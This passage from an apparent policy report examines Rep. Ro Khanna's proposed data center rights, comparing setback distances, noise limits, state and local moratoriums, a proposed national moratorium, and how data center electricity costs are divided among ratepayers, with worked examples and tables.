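Local setbacks range from tens of feet to half a mile. Glynn County, Georgia, adopted a 50-foot setback in April 2026, although the usual recommendation is 200 to 500 feet, according to The Current's *Glynn County to vote on zoning* (2026). Fairfax County has stricter rules for backup generators than for the data center building, according to Data Center Frontier's *Northern Virginia's Fairfax County Tightens Data Center Rules*. Two rural ordinances require 1,000 feet, according to Corridor Business Journal's *Linn County data center ordinance gets final approval* and Cardinal News' *Stricter data center regulations approved in Henry County* (2026).

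The AI Now Institute calls half a mile the bare minimum and describes Tempe's 500 feet as the strongest rule any city had passed. Nashville's council has since gone much further, setting a half-mile distance for large data centers and banning the largest campuses in July 2026. The city government called the half mile "somewhat of an outlier" in a report, according to NewsChannel 5's *New strict data center rules in Nashville*.

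The table also includes two decisions reported in Focal News' *Franklin Advances Half-Mile Buffer for Data Centers* (2026). The last column shows how much land each distance rules out around a single point.

| Place or proposal | Minimum distance | Status and details | Acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glynn County, Georgia | 50 feet | Adopted | 0.2 |
| Fairfax County, Virginia | 200 feet | Adopted; 300 feet for generators | 3 |
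| Tempe, Arizona | 500 feet | Adopted | 18 |
| Montgomery County, Tennessee | 500 feet | Adopted | 18 |
| Linn County, Iowa | 1,000 feet | Adopted; 200 feet from property lines | 72 |
| Henry County, Virginia | 1,000 feet | Adopted; 500 feet beside industrial land | 72 |
| Khanna's resolution | 2,500 feet | Proposed | 451 |
| Nashville, Tennessee | 2,640 feet | Adopted for large data centers; 100 or 500 feet for smaller ones | 503 |
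| Franklin, Tennessee | 2,640 feet | Advanced, not final | 503 |
| Florida House committee | 5 miles | Proposed in February 2026 | 50,265 |

Nashville's rule has an advantage over Khanna's because the required distance varies with the size of the data center. Khanna would apply the same 2,500 feet to a small server building and to a campus with dozens of generators. Nashville also protects parks, zoos and religious institutions, which are not on Khanna's list.

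### A distance or a limit at the property line

A local government can instead limit the noise that reaches the edge of a data center's property, which targets the harm more directly than a fixed distance does. According to JLARC, whether neighbors hear a data center depends on its design, its cooling system, the terrain and the surrounding buildings. A 2,500-foot rule would forbid a quiet data center at 2,000 feet and allow a loud one at 2,600, and the loud one's developer would have no reason to buy quieter fans.

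Distance also reduces noise only gradually. In open air, sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so moving from 500 to 2,500 feet away lowers it by about 14. A hum of 59 decibels would fall to about 45, which is still within the range of 40 to 59 decibels that JLARC found for the Virginia data centers that drew complaints.

But those measurements also show a weakness of ordinary noise limits. Most were below the 55 or 60 decibels that the local ordinances allowed, because residents were bothered by a constant hum rather than loud noise. A work group in Indiana tried to address this by measuring low-frequency sound separately and comparing it with the background level, according to Franklin County, Indiana's *Data Center Community Fact Sheet* (2026).

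A noise limit also has to be enforced after the data center opens. Residents of one neighborhood in Prince William County, Virginia, complained about noise in May 2022, and the owner had not fully solved the problem by October 2024. Officials can check a distance on a map before construction begins. Unlike a noise limit, a setback also keeps trucks, bright lights and exhaust away from homes.

The most sensible rule is probably a moderate setback and a strict noise limit. Nashville uses both, and requires noise monitoring around the clock. A developer could be allowed to build closer if it proved with a sound study that the nearest homes would stay quiet. Khanna asks for strict noise limits in his sixth right, so a bill based on his list could include both, but his text makes no exception to the 2,500 feet for quieter designs.

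### Would data centers move to the countryside?

A 2,500-foot setback would probably push more data centers into rural areas by closing off most suburban sites, but developers are already going there. Nearly 70% of proposed data centers are in rural areas, according to The Nation's Health, citing Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026). Land is cheaper there, and most of the rural projects in one data set are within five miles of a high-voltage power line, as KQ2 reported.

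The 2,500-foot distance would also protect a farmhouse as fully as a house in a subdivision, unlike some local rules. Jefferson County, Missouri, had a 500-foot setback that applied only beside housing denser than one home per two acres. Commissioner Chris Moenster objected that people in dense and less dense areas "deserve the same protection under the law", according to Leader Publications.

In Coweta County, Georgia, the developer Prologis plans a data center campus on 832 rural acres, with its closest building about 1,000 feet from an elementary school. Khanna's 2,500-foot minimum would rule out that building. Rural areas would therefore get more data centers, but fewer beside their homes and schools. Residents would still live with the construction traffic, new power lines and loss of farmland.

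Khanna has said that data centers should not go on farmland either, according to ModernAction's *Rep. Ro Khanna proposes 'Data Center Bill of Rights'*, a summary of NBC News coverage. His resolution does not mention farmland, so the first right would not stop a data center from being built on a field with no protected building within 2,500 feet. The two goals also conflict, because flat land with few houses is often farmland, and a longer distance from homes pushes data centers toward it. If Congress protected both homes and farmland, a farming county might have only its industrial zones left for data centers, and these are often close to houses.

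Some local governments already protect farmland through zoning. Prince William County prohibits data centers in agricultural districts, and the AI Now Institute advises other local governments to refuse to rezone farmland. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The developer sued immediately, and the township settled. The project will use 250 acres, the rest will remain farmland or open land, and the community will receive $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services.

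## Statewide pauses and the proposed national moratorium

Khanna's fourth right would let a state pause new data centers until it passed "real protections" for electricity bills and water supplies and gave communities "a genuine say over what gets built in their backyard".

A state can already pause data centers by passing a law or, in some cases, by withholding its own permits. The fourth right would therefore add little unless Congress or a federal agency tried to override a state's pause.

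### What the resolution leaves open

Khanna specified the condition for ending a pause, but not what would trigger it, which projects it would cover, or how long it would last.

The resolution sets no conditions for a pause, so a state could adopt one before anyone had proposed a data center there. "New data centers" could mean buildings of any size, and it is unclear whether the phrase includes expansions or projects that already have some permits. Khanna also did not set a maximum length for the pause or say whether the legislature, governor or voters would adopt it.

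The condition for ending a pause would be hard to apply because someone would have to judge whether a state's protections were "real". On a strict reading, a state might never meet the condition, because data centers in a neighboring state can raise prices on their shared grid.

An open-ended pause also gives legislators who want no data centers a reason to vote against the protections, since the pause continues until the protections pass. A fixed end date instead lets developers and their allies stall until the pause expires.

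### New York

New York was the first state to adopt a pause. Governor Kathy Hochul said in May 2026 that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but on July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62, which imposed a moratorium for up to a year. The order covers new or expanded data centers that can use at least 50 megawatts, enough to power more than 45,000 homes, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

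Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must put on hold any discretionary permit (one that officials can refuse on the merits) if the application was incomplete when the order took effect. Local governments can still issue their own approvals. Data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research are exempt, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*.

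During the pause, the Department of Public Service must study the effects of data centers across the state and hold a public hearing. The permits stay on hold until the department issues its final study and findings, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* New York's pause can therefore end without any new protections, unlike a pause under Khanna's fourth right.

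It is also unclear how much a governor can do without the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists the governor's power to suspend permit processing among the order's unsettled legal questions.

On June 4, the legislature had passed its own one-year pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. It would apply to data centers of 20 megawatts or more and exempt only those used for public research, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The act also contains permanent rules, such as separate electricity and water rates for data centers, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026). The act is closer to what Khanna asks for because its protections would become law along with the pause.

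Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the act by late October. She has until the end of the year to decide. The technology trade group Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the act. Voters supported the order by two to one in an August poll by Siena University.

New York is a fairly small market for data centers, so its pause affects fewer projects than one in Virginia or Texas would. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) counted six planned data centers in New York in February 2026, compared with 170 in Texas and 287 in Virginia. Hochul said the state had 30 pending applications, so Pew's count may have missed early-stage projects or become out of date.

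### Maine, Texas and Oregon

Maine nearly enacted a pause before New York. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused data centers larger than 20 megawatts until 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and on ratepayers. According to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a data center planned in Jay, where a mill had closed in 2023. Mills said she would have signed it with that exemption.

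The legislature failed to override the veto. Mills later created an advisory council by executive order and signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business development tax incentives, according to McGuireWoods (2026).

In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers until the grid operator, ERCOT, finished an audit of proposed projects. Developers must tell the auditors how much power and water they expect to use, who owns the project and which subsidies it would receive, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Abbott could order this by letter because the agency issues the permits. Hill County had tried to pause data centers four months earlier but had no comparable authority.

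Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon began more cautiously, stopping state agencies on September 8 from selling or leasing state land for data centers through July 1, 2027, as Porter (2026) reported in *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*. In October she extended the pause to air and water pollution permits, which most large data centers need even on private land. Kotek said the pause would give her time to consider an advisory committee's recommendations and lawmakers time to act in their 2027 session. Amazon said Oregon could lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars of investment as a result, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

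### How many pauses there are

By early December 2026, governors had ordered broad pauses on data center permits in at least three states: New York, Texas and Oregon. In late October, at least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count that WXXI News cited.

Local pauses are far more common than statewide ones. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by early October (KGTV, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). At the end of June, just over 300 had been adopted since 2023 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most were pauses to give officials time to write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

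The total has probably passed 500 since then, because voters approved dozens of new limits in November and councils have continued to adopt them. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause in early December, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Fewer are probably in force, since many pauses last only a few months and some places, such as Hill County, repealed theirs.

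### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York want a national moratorium. Sanders introduced S. 4214 in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez sponsored the House version, H.R. 9442.

Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would cover any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover other data centers above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

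From the day the bill became law, no one could start or continue building or upgrading such a data center. Crews would have to stop work on unfinished buildings, which New York's order does not require. Because the definition includes equipment such as server racks, an operator that replaced old AI chips with new ones might also be breaking the law.

The moratorium would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met three sets of conditions:

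- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release.
- The economic gains from AI and robotics would have to benefit workers, partly through policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth.
- New and upgraded data centers could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to approve or reject them.

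The last set resembles Khanna's list, but the other two concern AI itself. A state could satisfy Khanna's fourth right without regulating any AI product. Under the Sanders bill, a town that wanted a data center would have to wait until Congress had also agreed on how to share the wealth from AI, even if the data center would not affect anyone's electricity bill.

A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions. The bill contains no fines, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

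The bill would also ban exports of computer hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The United States does not have such laws yet either, so the ban would probably cover most of the world at first.

Daly (2026) reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected a moratorium, some because they feared it would help China. The House version had 13 cosponsors in July, according to Cole.

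The table compares the bill with Khanna's fourth right and the state measures.

| Measure | Status | What it would stop or has stopped | Minimum size | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's fourth right | Proposed | New data centers | Not stated | State protections for bills, water and a community say |
| New York order | Signed in July 2026 | State environmental permits | 50 megawatts | A final state study, within a year |
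| New York bill | Passed; undecided in late October | State permits | 20 megawatts | One year |
| Maine bill | Vetoed | New data centers | Above 20 megawatts | A date in 2027 |
| Texas order | Issued in September 2026 | State environmental permits | None reported | The end of ERCOT's audit |
| Oregon order | Expanded in October 2026 | Air and water permits | None reported | July 2027 |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Proposed | Construction and upgrades | None if used for AI at scale; otherwise above 20 megawatts | A later act of Congress |

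### Khanna, Shapiro and Garrity on Pennsylvania

Khanna told his Philadelphia audience in July that moratoriums should be up to each state and community, and that his proposal would give every community "the right to say yes or not". He mentioned San Jose, California, as a city that had reached an agreement with developers. Chris Rabb, a Pennsylvania legislator running for Congress who appeared with Khanna that day, wanted a federal moratorium.

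Khanna later called for a pause in Pennsylvania until the state adopted more protections and local controls. "Some of my own constituents aren't going to like that," he told The Philadelphia Inquirer. His call is consistent with leaving the decision to each state, because he can still have an opinion about what one state should do.

Khanna asked for more than Governor Josh Shapiro had proposed at the time. Stacy Garrity, the state treasurer and Shapiro's Republican opponent in the 2026 election, had also called for a pause, but not an extended moratorium.

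On August 18 Shapiro signed an executive order that sets permitting rules for data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts but does not impose a pause. Developers who sign a binding agreement to meet the state's standards on energy, water and other matters get a faster review for state environmental permits. Those who refuse must obtain every local approval and water authorization before the state will review their applications, according to The National Law Review's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers*.

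Developers need local approval on either route. According to Aton and Marshall's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (2026), the order will therefore effectively halt projects that local officials oppose. It does not make every developer accept the state's standards, and Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) describes the order as a bet that developers will choose to follow them.

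Amazon and QTS, a data center company, signed the first four agreements in early December. All four projects had local approval, according to Times Leader's *LEGISLATIVE ROUNDUP*. Kline Township's supervisors had voted unanimously for Amazon's campus on September 30, and in October Salem Township had expanded the area where it allows data centers. The pause Khanna wanted could have delayed these projects even though the townships had agreed to them.

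### When a town wants the data center

Umatilla, a city in eastern Oregon, objects to Kotek's pause for this reason. In October, five of its six council members voted to declare a state of emergency over the "threat of widespread financial loss", according to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026). City officials said the pause threatened about $6 million in expected city revenue, more than $5 billion in private investment and at least 1,000 construction jobs, according to TechRadar's *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban*.

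Umatilla's reserves were historically high, but it had planned to put some of the new revenue toward a police station and its water system. The declaration cannot restart the permits, which the state issues, but it authorizes the city manager to challenge the pause in court.

Khanna's third right does not mention a city's power to allow data centers, so Kotek's pause may not violate it. But Umatilla could argue that a city also "regulates" data centers when it allows them on certain conditions. On that reading, the third and fourth rights conflict.

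Congress could resolve the conflict by protecting only a town's right to refuse data centers. A developer would then need the consent of both the town and the state. Umatilla would lose its data centers while the pause lasted, and its residents would lose the right to say yes that Khanna described in Philadelphia.

A reasonable argument for this is that a data center can raise electricity bills or strain water supplies far beyond the town that collects the taxes. But supporters of West Virginia's law also cited effects beyond the host county to justify overriding local refusals. Congress would need another reason to protect only refusals. The best one is probably that a state can lift a pause after a year, while a data center may stay for decades.

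A state could also exempt towns that vote for a data center. Umatilla could then go ahead, but the pause would no longer protect its neighbors' bills or water. Developers would also have a reason to look for towns so short of money that they would accept poor terms.

Massachusetts reduces this risk by combining local consent with state rules. Under an executive order from Governor Maura Healey, a large data center needs local approval and a community benefit agreement before the state will consider its permits, and it must meet state standards. "Unless a community says yes to a data center, we're saying no," Healey said, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Order Requires Local Approval, Benefit Agreements for Data Centers*. This approach comes closest to Khanna's stated aim, but it requires a state to have its standards ready, and many states adopt a pause because they don't have them yet.

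South Dakota considered a statewide moratorium but instead passed a law that lets local governments ban or regulate data centers. The law also protects residential ratepayers and requires water use projections, according to Commercial Property Executive's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. A state that can agree on such protections quickly may not need a pause.

A narrower option is to exempt particular projects, as Mills wanted for the one in Jay. That would protect a town that has already made plans around a data center, but not one that attracts a developer a month later. It would also reward developers with the influence to get an exemption, and if many did, the pause would stop very few projects.

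A short, fixed time limit would reduce the harm to towns like Umatilla under any of these arrangements, though even a short pause can lead a developer to build in another state instead.

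## Electricity bills, clean energy, air pollution and noise

Khanna's fifth right concerns electricity bills, and his sixth concerns clean energy, air pollution and noise. A developer can satisfy one of these rights in a way that undermines the other. A data center that draws power from the public grid can raise other customers' bills. If it burns gas in its own turbines instead, it avoids adding demand to the grid, but people nearby breathe the exhaust and hear the machines.

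### How a data center affects other customers' bills

An electricity bill pays for power and for the lines and equipment that deliver it. A data center can make both more expensive.

Data centers' effect on power prices is easiest to see in the auctions of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plant owners to commit to having their plants available in a future year, and the plants in an area generally receive the same price. When data centers add to demand, PJM has to accept more expensive offers. Existing customers then pay the higher price too, even if they use no more electricity than before.

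PJM's July 2026 auction reached the federally approved price cap for the third time in a row and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion in charges to data centers, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*. That estimate was preliminary, and some customers will pay less because their suppliers had already fixed a price. PJM calculated that the auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap.

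Customers can end up paying for data centers in another state. Maryland's official advocate for ratepayers, David Lapp, said that "hardly any" of the data centers behind the price increases are in Maryland. His office complained to federal regulators in May that PJM's rules assign Marylanders $2 billion of the cost of transmission lines for data centers, which would add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years. If a Maryland county used Khanna's second right to reject every data center, its residents would still pay for the ones in Virginia.

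A utility also has to build local equipment, such as substations, for each large data center. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states had passed on $4.3 billion of these connection costs to all their customers in one year. If the developer cancels the project or leaves early, the utility still has to pay for the equipment, and it usually does so by charging its other customers.

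But a data center can also lower bills, because many of a utility's costs stay the same however much electricity it sells. If a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another billion kilowatt-hours and the utility needs no new equipment, that charge can fall to about 9.1 cents.

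### What studies have found

Past growth in demand seems to have lowered electricity prices more often than it raised them. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that prices tended to fall, after inflation, in states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024. On average, a 10% increase in demand went with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. This is a correlation, and cheap electricity also attracts data centers, but the result is consistent with fixed costs being spread over more sales.

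Forecasts are less encouraging because much of the spare capacity is gone, and new power plants and lines often cost more than the old ones. Virginia's audit commission, JLARC, found in a 2024 report that data centers were paying their share under the rates at the time. But it estimated that by 2040 growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to the bill of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility.

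The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to account for nearly three-quarters of the growth in US power demand from 2026 to 2035. That would contribute to a 46% increase in wholesale electricity prices, according to T&D World's *BAAJA to Change U.S. Energy Permitting, but Bottlenecks Remain*. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because wholesale power is only part of what they cover.

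The past savings and the forecast increases are compatible, because the first data center in an area may use existing equipment that was underused, and later ones may need a new power plant.

### A worked example

Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a substation, lines and other equipment for one data center. Paying this off, including interest and a return for the utility's shareholders, costs $50 million a year for 20 years. The data center pays 60% of that, and the utility's 800,000 households pay the remaining $20 million a year, or $25 each.

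Household bills could fall if the data center also helped pay for the older grid. Suppose it paid $60 million a year toward lines built before it arrived, and households received 40% of that money through lower rates. Each household would save $30, so its bill would fall by $5 overall.

A large-load tariff, which sets special prices and contract terms for very large customers, can move more of the $50 million to the data center. Its most important term is usually a minimum payment. Ohio's utility commission approved an influential example in July 2025 for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. For up to 12 years, new data centers larger than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. They must also prove they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

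The table applies an 85% minimum to the hypothetical $500 million upgrade. It assumes that households pay whatever the data center doesn't, although shops and factories would normally pay some of it.

| Situation | Data center pays per year | Households pay per year | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rates, 40% charged to households | $30 million | $20 million | $25 |
| Data center responsible for the full cost, uses all its capacity | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
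| Same, but it uses half its capacity and has no minimum payment | $25 million | $25 million | $31.25 |
| Same, with an 85% minimum payment | $42.5 million | $7.5 million | $9.38 |
| Data center leaves and owes nothing more | $0 | $50 million | $62.50 |

Suppose the data center leaves after five years. With a 12-year contract, the company would owe the minimum for seven more years, and each household would pay $9.38 a year during that time. For the last eight of the 20 years, each household would pay the full $62.50 a year, unless the utility found another customer for the equipment. A tariff can prevent this shortfall by requiring an exit fee equal to the entire unpaid cost.

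The utility also needs a way to collect the money. A contract with a shell company that owns nothing else is worth little if the company fails, so utilities ask for a deposit, a bank guarantee or a promise of payment from the parent company before they build.

A strict tariff can prevent some of the spending. Developers often ask several utilities for power for the same project, so a utility would build far too much if it believed every request. The requests AEP Ohio was considering fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after its tariff took effect.

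### No increase, or no increase caused by data centers

Taken literally, Khanna's fifth right would freeze electricity rates for households and small businesses. This would also block increases unrelated to data centers, such as those caused by storms, fuel prices and old poles that need replacing. Utilities might delay repairs, and they could challenge the freeze in court because the Supreme Court has held for about a century that regulators must give them a chance to earn a fair return.

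Khanna more likely meant that data centers should not cause any increase, since his fourth right asks for state protections that "stop ratepayers from seeing higher electricity bills" because of them. That demand is more reasonable but harder to check. Customers can see on their bills whether the rate went up, but to find out whether a data center caused the increase, a regulator has to estimate what the rate would have been without it.

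If $150 million of the $500 million upgrade would have gone toward replacing worn-out equipment anyway, the data center would have caused only $350 million of the spending, or $35 million a year. Households could pay the other $15 million a year, or $18.75 each, without subsidizing the data center. A data center company that wanted to pay less would argue that more of the old equipment was due for replacement, and the utility knows more about the equipment's condition than anyone else.

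The effect on regional power prices is even harder to estimate. An analyst has to model the grid with and without the data centers and decide which old plants would have closed and which new ones would have opened. Bowring's 38% depends on these choices, and people with an interest in the result can dispute them.

How regulators divide a cost can matter as much as its size. PJM plans a one-time purchase of additional capacity on 15-year terms. According to Phillips, Lapp's office calculated that the original plan could cost Potomac Edison households up to $10.63 a month, but Baltimore Gas and Electric households only up to 39 cents. These figures assume the maximum price and that households pay the whole cost. PJM has since proposed dividing the cost according to where large users are adding demand.

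### The new federal law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026, uses the narrower meaning of "no increase". The Senate passed it 62 to 33 in November, and the House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

The added retail cost that utilities may not shift to other customers includes power generation, storage, transmission lines and local equipment. According to PJ Media's *Trump Signed the Permitting Law* (2026), Section 2107 of the law defines this cost as the spending the utility would have avoided if it had never agreed to serve the site, and calls for a "reasonable assessment". The data center's owner or operator remains responsible for the cost even if it stops buying power early.

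Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026) explains that utilities will need financial assurances or contributions before they build for new data centers. The retail rule covers data centers that need at least 20 megawatts, including projects that would reach that size in phases, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced. The rule does not reopen arrangements that regulators have already approved.

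The rule is a minimum. States can charge a data center more than the cost it adds and use the difference to cut other customers' rates. They can also require it to obtain new power generation or to accept limits on how much electricity it draws from the grid.

The law also changes what data centers pay for interstate transmission. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has 90 days, until early March 2027, to revise its pricing policy and propose a rule. The final rule is due within a year after that. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), a paper supported by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, estimated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat who sponsored the bill, said this would happen over the next decade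 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

Households will probably save a modest amount. At the signing, Trump said the law was projected to cut the typical household's delivery bill by at least $400 a year, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates far smaller savings. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026) puts the average saving at $41 to $66 in 2035, including the effects of faster approval of power lines, gas pipelines and wind farms as well as the data center rules. Rhodium's earlier analysis of the bill as introduced, *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), found savings of $50 to $78 in 2040.

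All these savings are relative to what bills would have been without the law, so a household could save $50 and still pay more than it does today.

The law also may not cover every cost that data centers cause. A Maryland utility may pay more for capacity because of data centers in Virginia. It doesn't serve those data centers, so even with the ban on shifting retail costs, it may have no one to charge but its own customers.

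### Other bills and state rules

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which the House passed by 417 to 3 before the November elections, is much weaker. It would require state regulators to consider, generally within two years, making data centers of 100 megawatts or more pay the full added cost of serving them, but regulators could decide against it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *House passes bill aimed at shielding consumers from data center electricity costs*. ExecutiveGov's *House Passes Bill to Curb Data Center Energy Costs* reported that Heinrich called it "basically a voluntary structure".

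The bill originally covered any project that would use 100 megawatts or more. A House committee narrowed it to data centers, even though technology companies wanted to be treated like other large power users, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Google and Microsoft supported the bill. No Senate vote had been reported by early December, and the bill would add little now that a stricter rule is law.

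Representative Landsman's *No Harm Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 8033, goes further than either. It would give FERC authority over retail rates for data centers with peak demand above 50 megawatts, require those data centers to pay for all the grid upgrades they need, and penalize violations. Congress.wiki (2026) warns that this would reduce state control over electricity prices. The bill showed no progress in the months after Landsman introduced it in March 2026.

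A bill by Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, would let grid operators delay or refuse to connect a data center that would make electricity unreliable or unaffordable, according to his office's summary. This is closer to Khanna's literal "no increase" than a rule about dividing costs is.

Oregon passed its own law, the POWER Act, in 2025. The state's utility commission has since approved a tariff that requires new large data centers served by Pacific Power to sign long-term contracts and cover the full cost of their service, according to T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff*.

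| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Size of data center | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Signed December 3 | 20 megawatts for the retail rule | Utilities may not shift added costs to others |
| H.R. 9340 | Passed by the House | 100 megawatts | States must consider a similar rule |
| H.R. 8033 | Introduced | Above 50 megawatts | FERC would control retail rates |
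| AEP Ohio tariff | In force since July 2025 | Above 25 megawatts | 85% minimum payment for up to 12 years |
| Pacific Power tariff, Oregon | Starts January 1, 2027 | 20 megawatts | Separate customer class pays its full cost |

The White House has also relied on voluntary promises. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers require, according to Financial Express' *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*. Households cannot enforce the pledge. Latitude Media describes large-load tariffs as essentially binding versions of the pledge.

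### What counts as clean and reliable energy

The promise to build or buy new power does not limit pollution, so a company can keep it by installing gas turbines. Khanna's sixth right would rule out some ways of keeping the promise, but his text does not define "clean" or "reliable".

Natural gas is reliable but not clean in the usual sense. Burning it emits less carbon dioxide than burning coal, but still a lot, along with nitrogen oxides that harm the lungs. Solar and wind power are clean, but a data center that runs day and night also needs batteries or another power source. Nuclear power is reliable, and it is clean if the word refers only to air pollution and greenhouse gases, but not if it also refers to radioactive waste.

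It also matters whether the clean power is new. If a data center buys the output of a nuclear plant that already supplies the grid, other customers have to get their electricity from somewhere else, often a gas plant. The data center can then describe its power as clean while total emissions rise.

Solar and wind farms can also sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour they produce, separately from the electricity itself. A data center that uses 100 megawatts around the clock could buy 876,000 certificates a year from solar farms in Texas and claim to run entirely on renewable energy, even though gas plants in Ohio supply it every night. A stricter rule would require clean power to be generated on the same grid and in the same hour that the data center uses it. Khanna's wording could allow either approach, and the difference in cost is large.

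The sixth right, as worded by the Office of Rep. Khanna, applies to "every data center", including those already operating, so they would have to change their power supply. A data center that plugs into the grid gets whatever mix of power the grid carries and could hardly comply without certificates or a contract for clean power.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the existing US grid could supply about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back for a small part of the year, reducing their total use by about 0.25% of its maximum. The grid would then need fewer new power plants, which would lower bills. The new federal law encourages such cutbacks by requiring cheaper transmission for eligible customers who accept interruptions, though it does not set the size of the discount, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires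 New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*.

A data center can cut its use of grid power by postponing some of its computing or switching to batteries. If it runs diesel generators instead, other customers still save money, but neighbors breathe the fumes on the hottest days of summer, when the grid is short of power and the air is often already bad.

### On-site turbines and the Memphis case

Developers often choose on-site gas turbines because a grid connection can take years. The turbines also protect other customers from the cost of new lines and higher prices in capacity auctions, but they can still raise the price of gas.

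The pollution depends on the equipment and its location. Burning gas at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and fine particles. A catalyst can remove most of the nitrogen oxides, but small turbines rented in a hurry may not have one. A large power plant usually has taller chimneys and is farther from homes.

The best-known case is Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It stands near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood that already had several industrial polluters. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents, photographed 35 turbines there from the air in the spring of 2025. It estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Local officials had not required an air permit because they treated the turbines as temporary equipment.

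The pollution measurements are mixed. Researchers at the University of Tennessee told Time magazine in 2025 that peak nitrogen dioxide levels immediately around the site had risen 79% since before it opened. Tests commissioned by the city that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only two days and left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Neither result shows how many people became ill because of the turbines. Estimating that would require several years of health records and a way to separate the turbines' effect from that of other polluters.

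In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines, with emission limits. The permit reduced the number of turbines, but residents had already lived beside the larger group for months with no limits. The Clean Air Act generally requires a permit before construction, so a rule already existed but was not enforced in Memphis. A new federal right would also have needed an agency willing to apply it on time.

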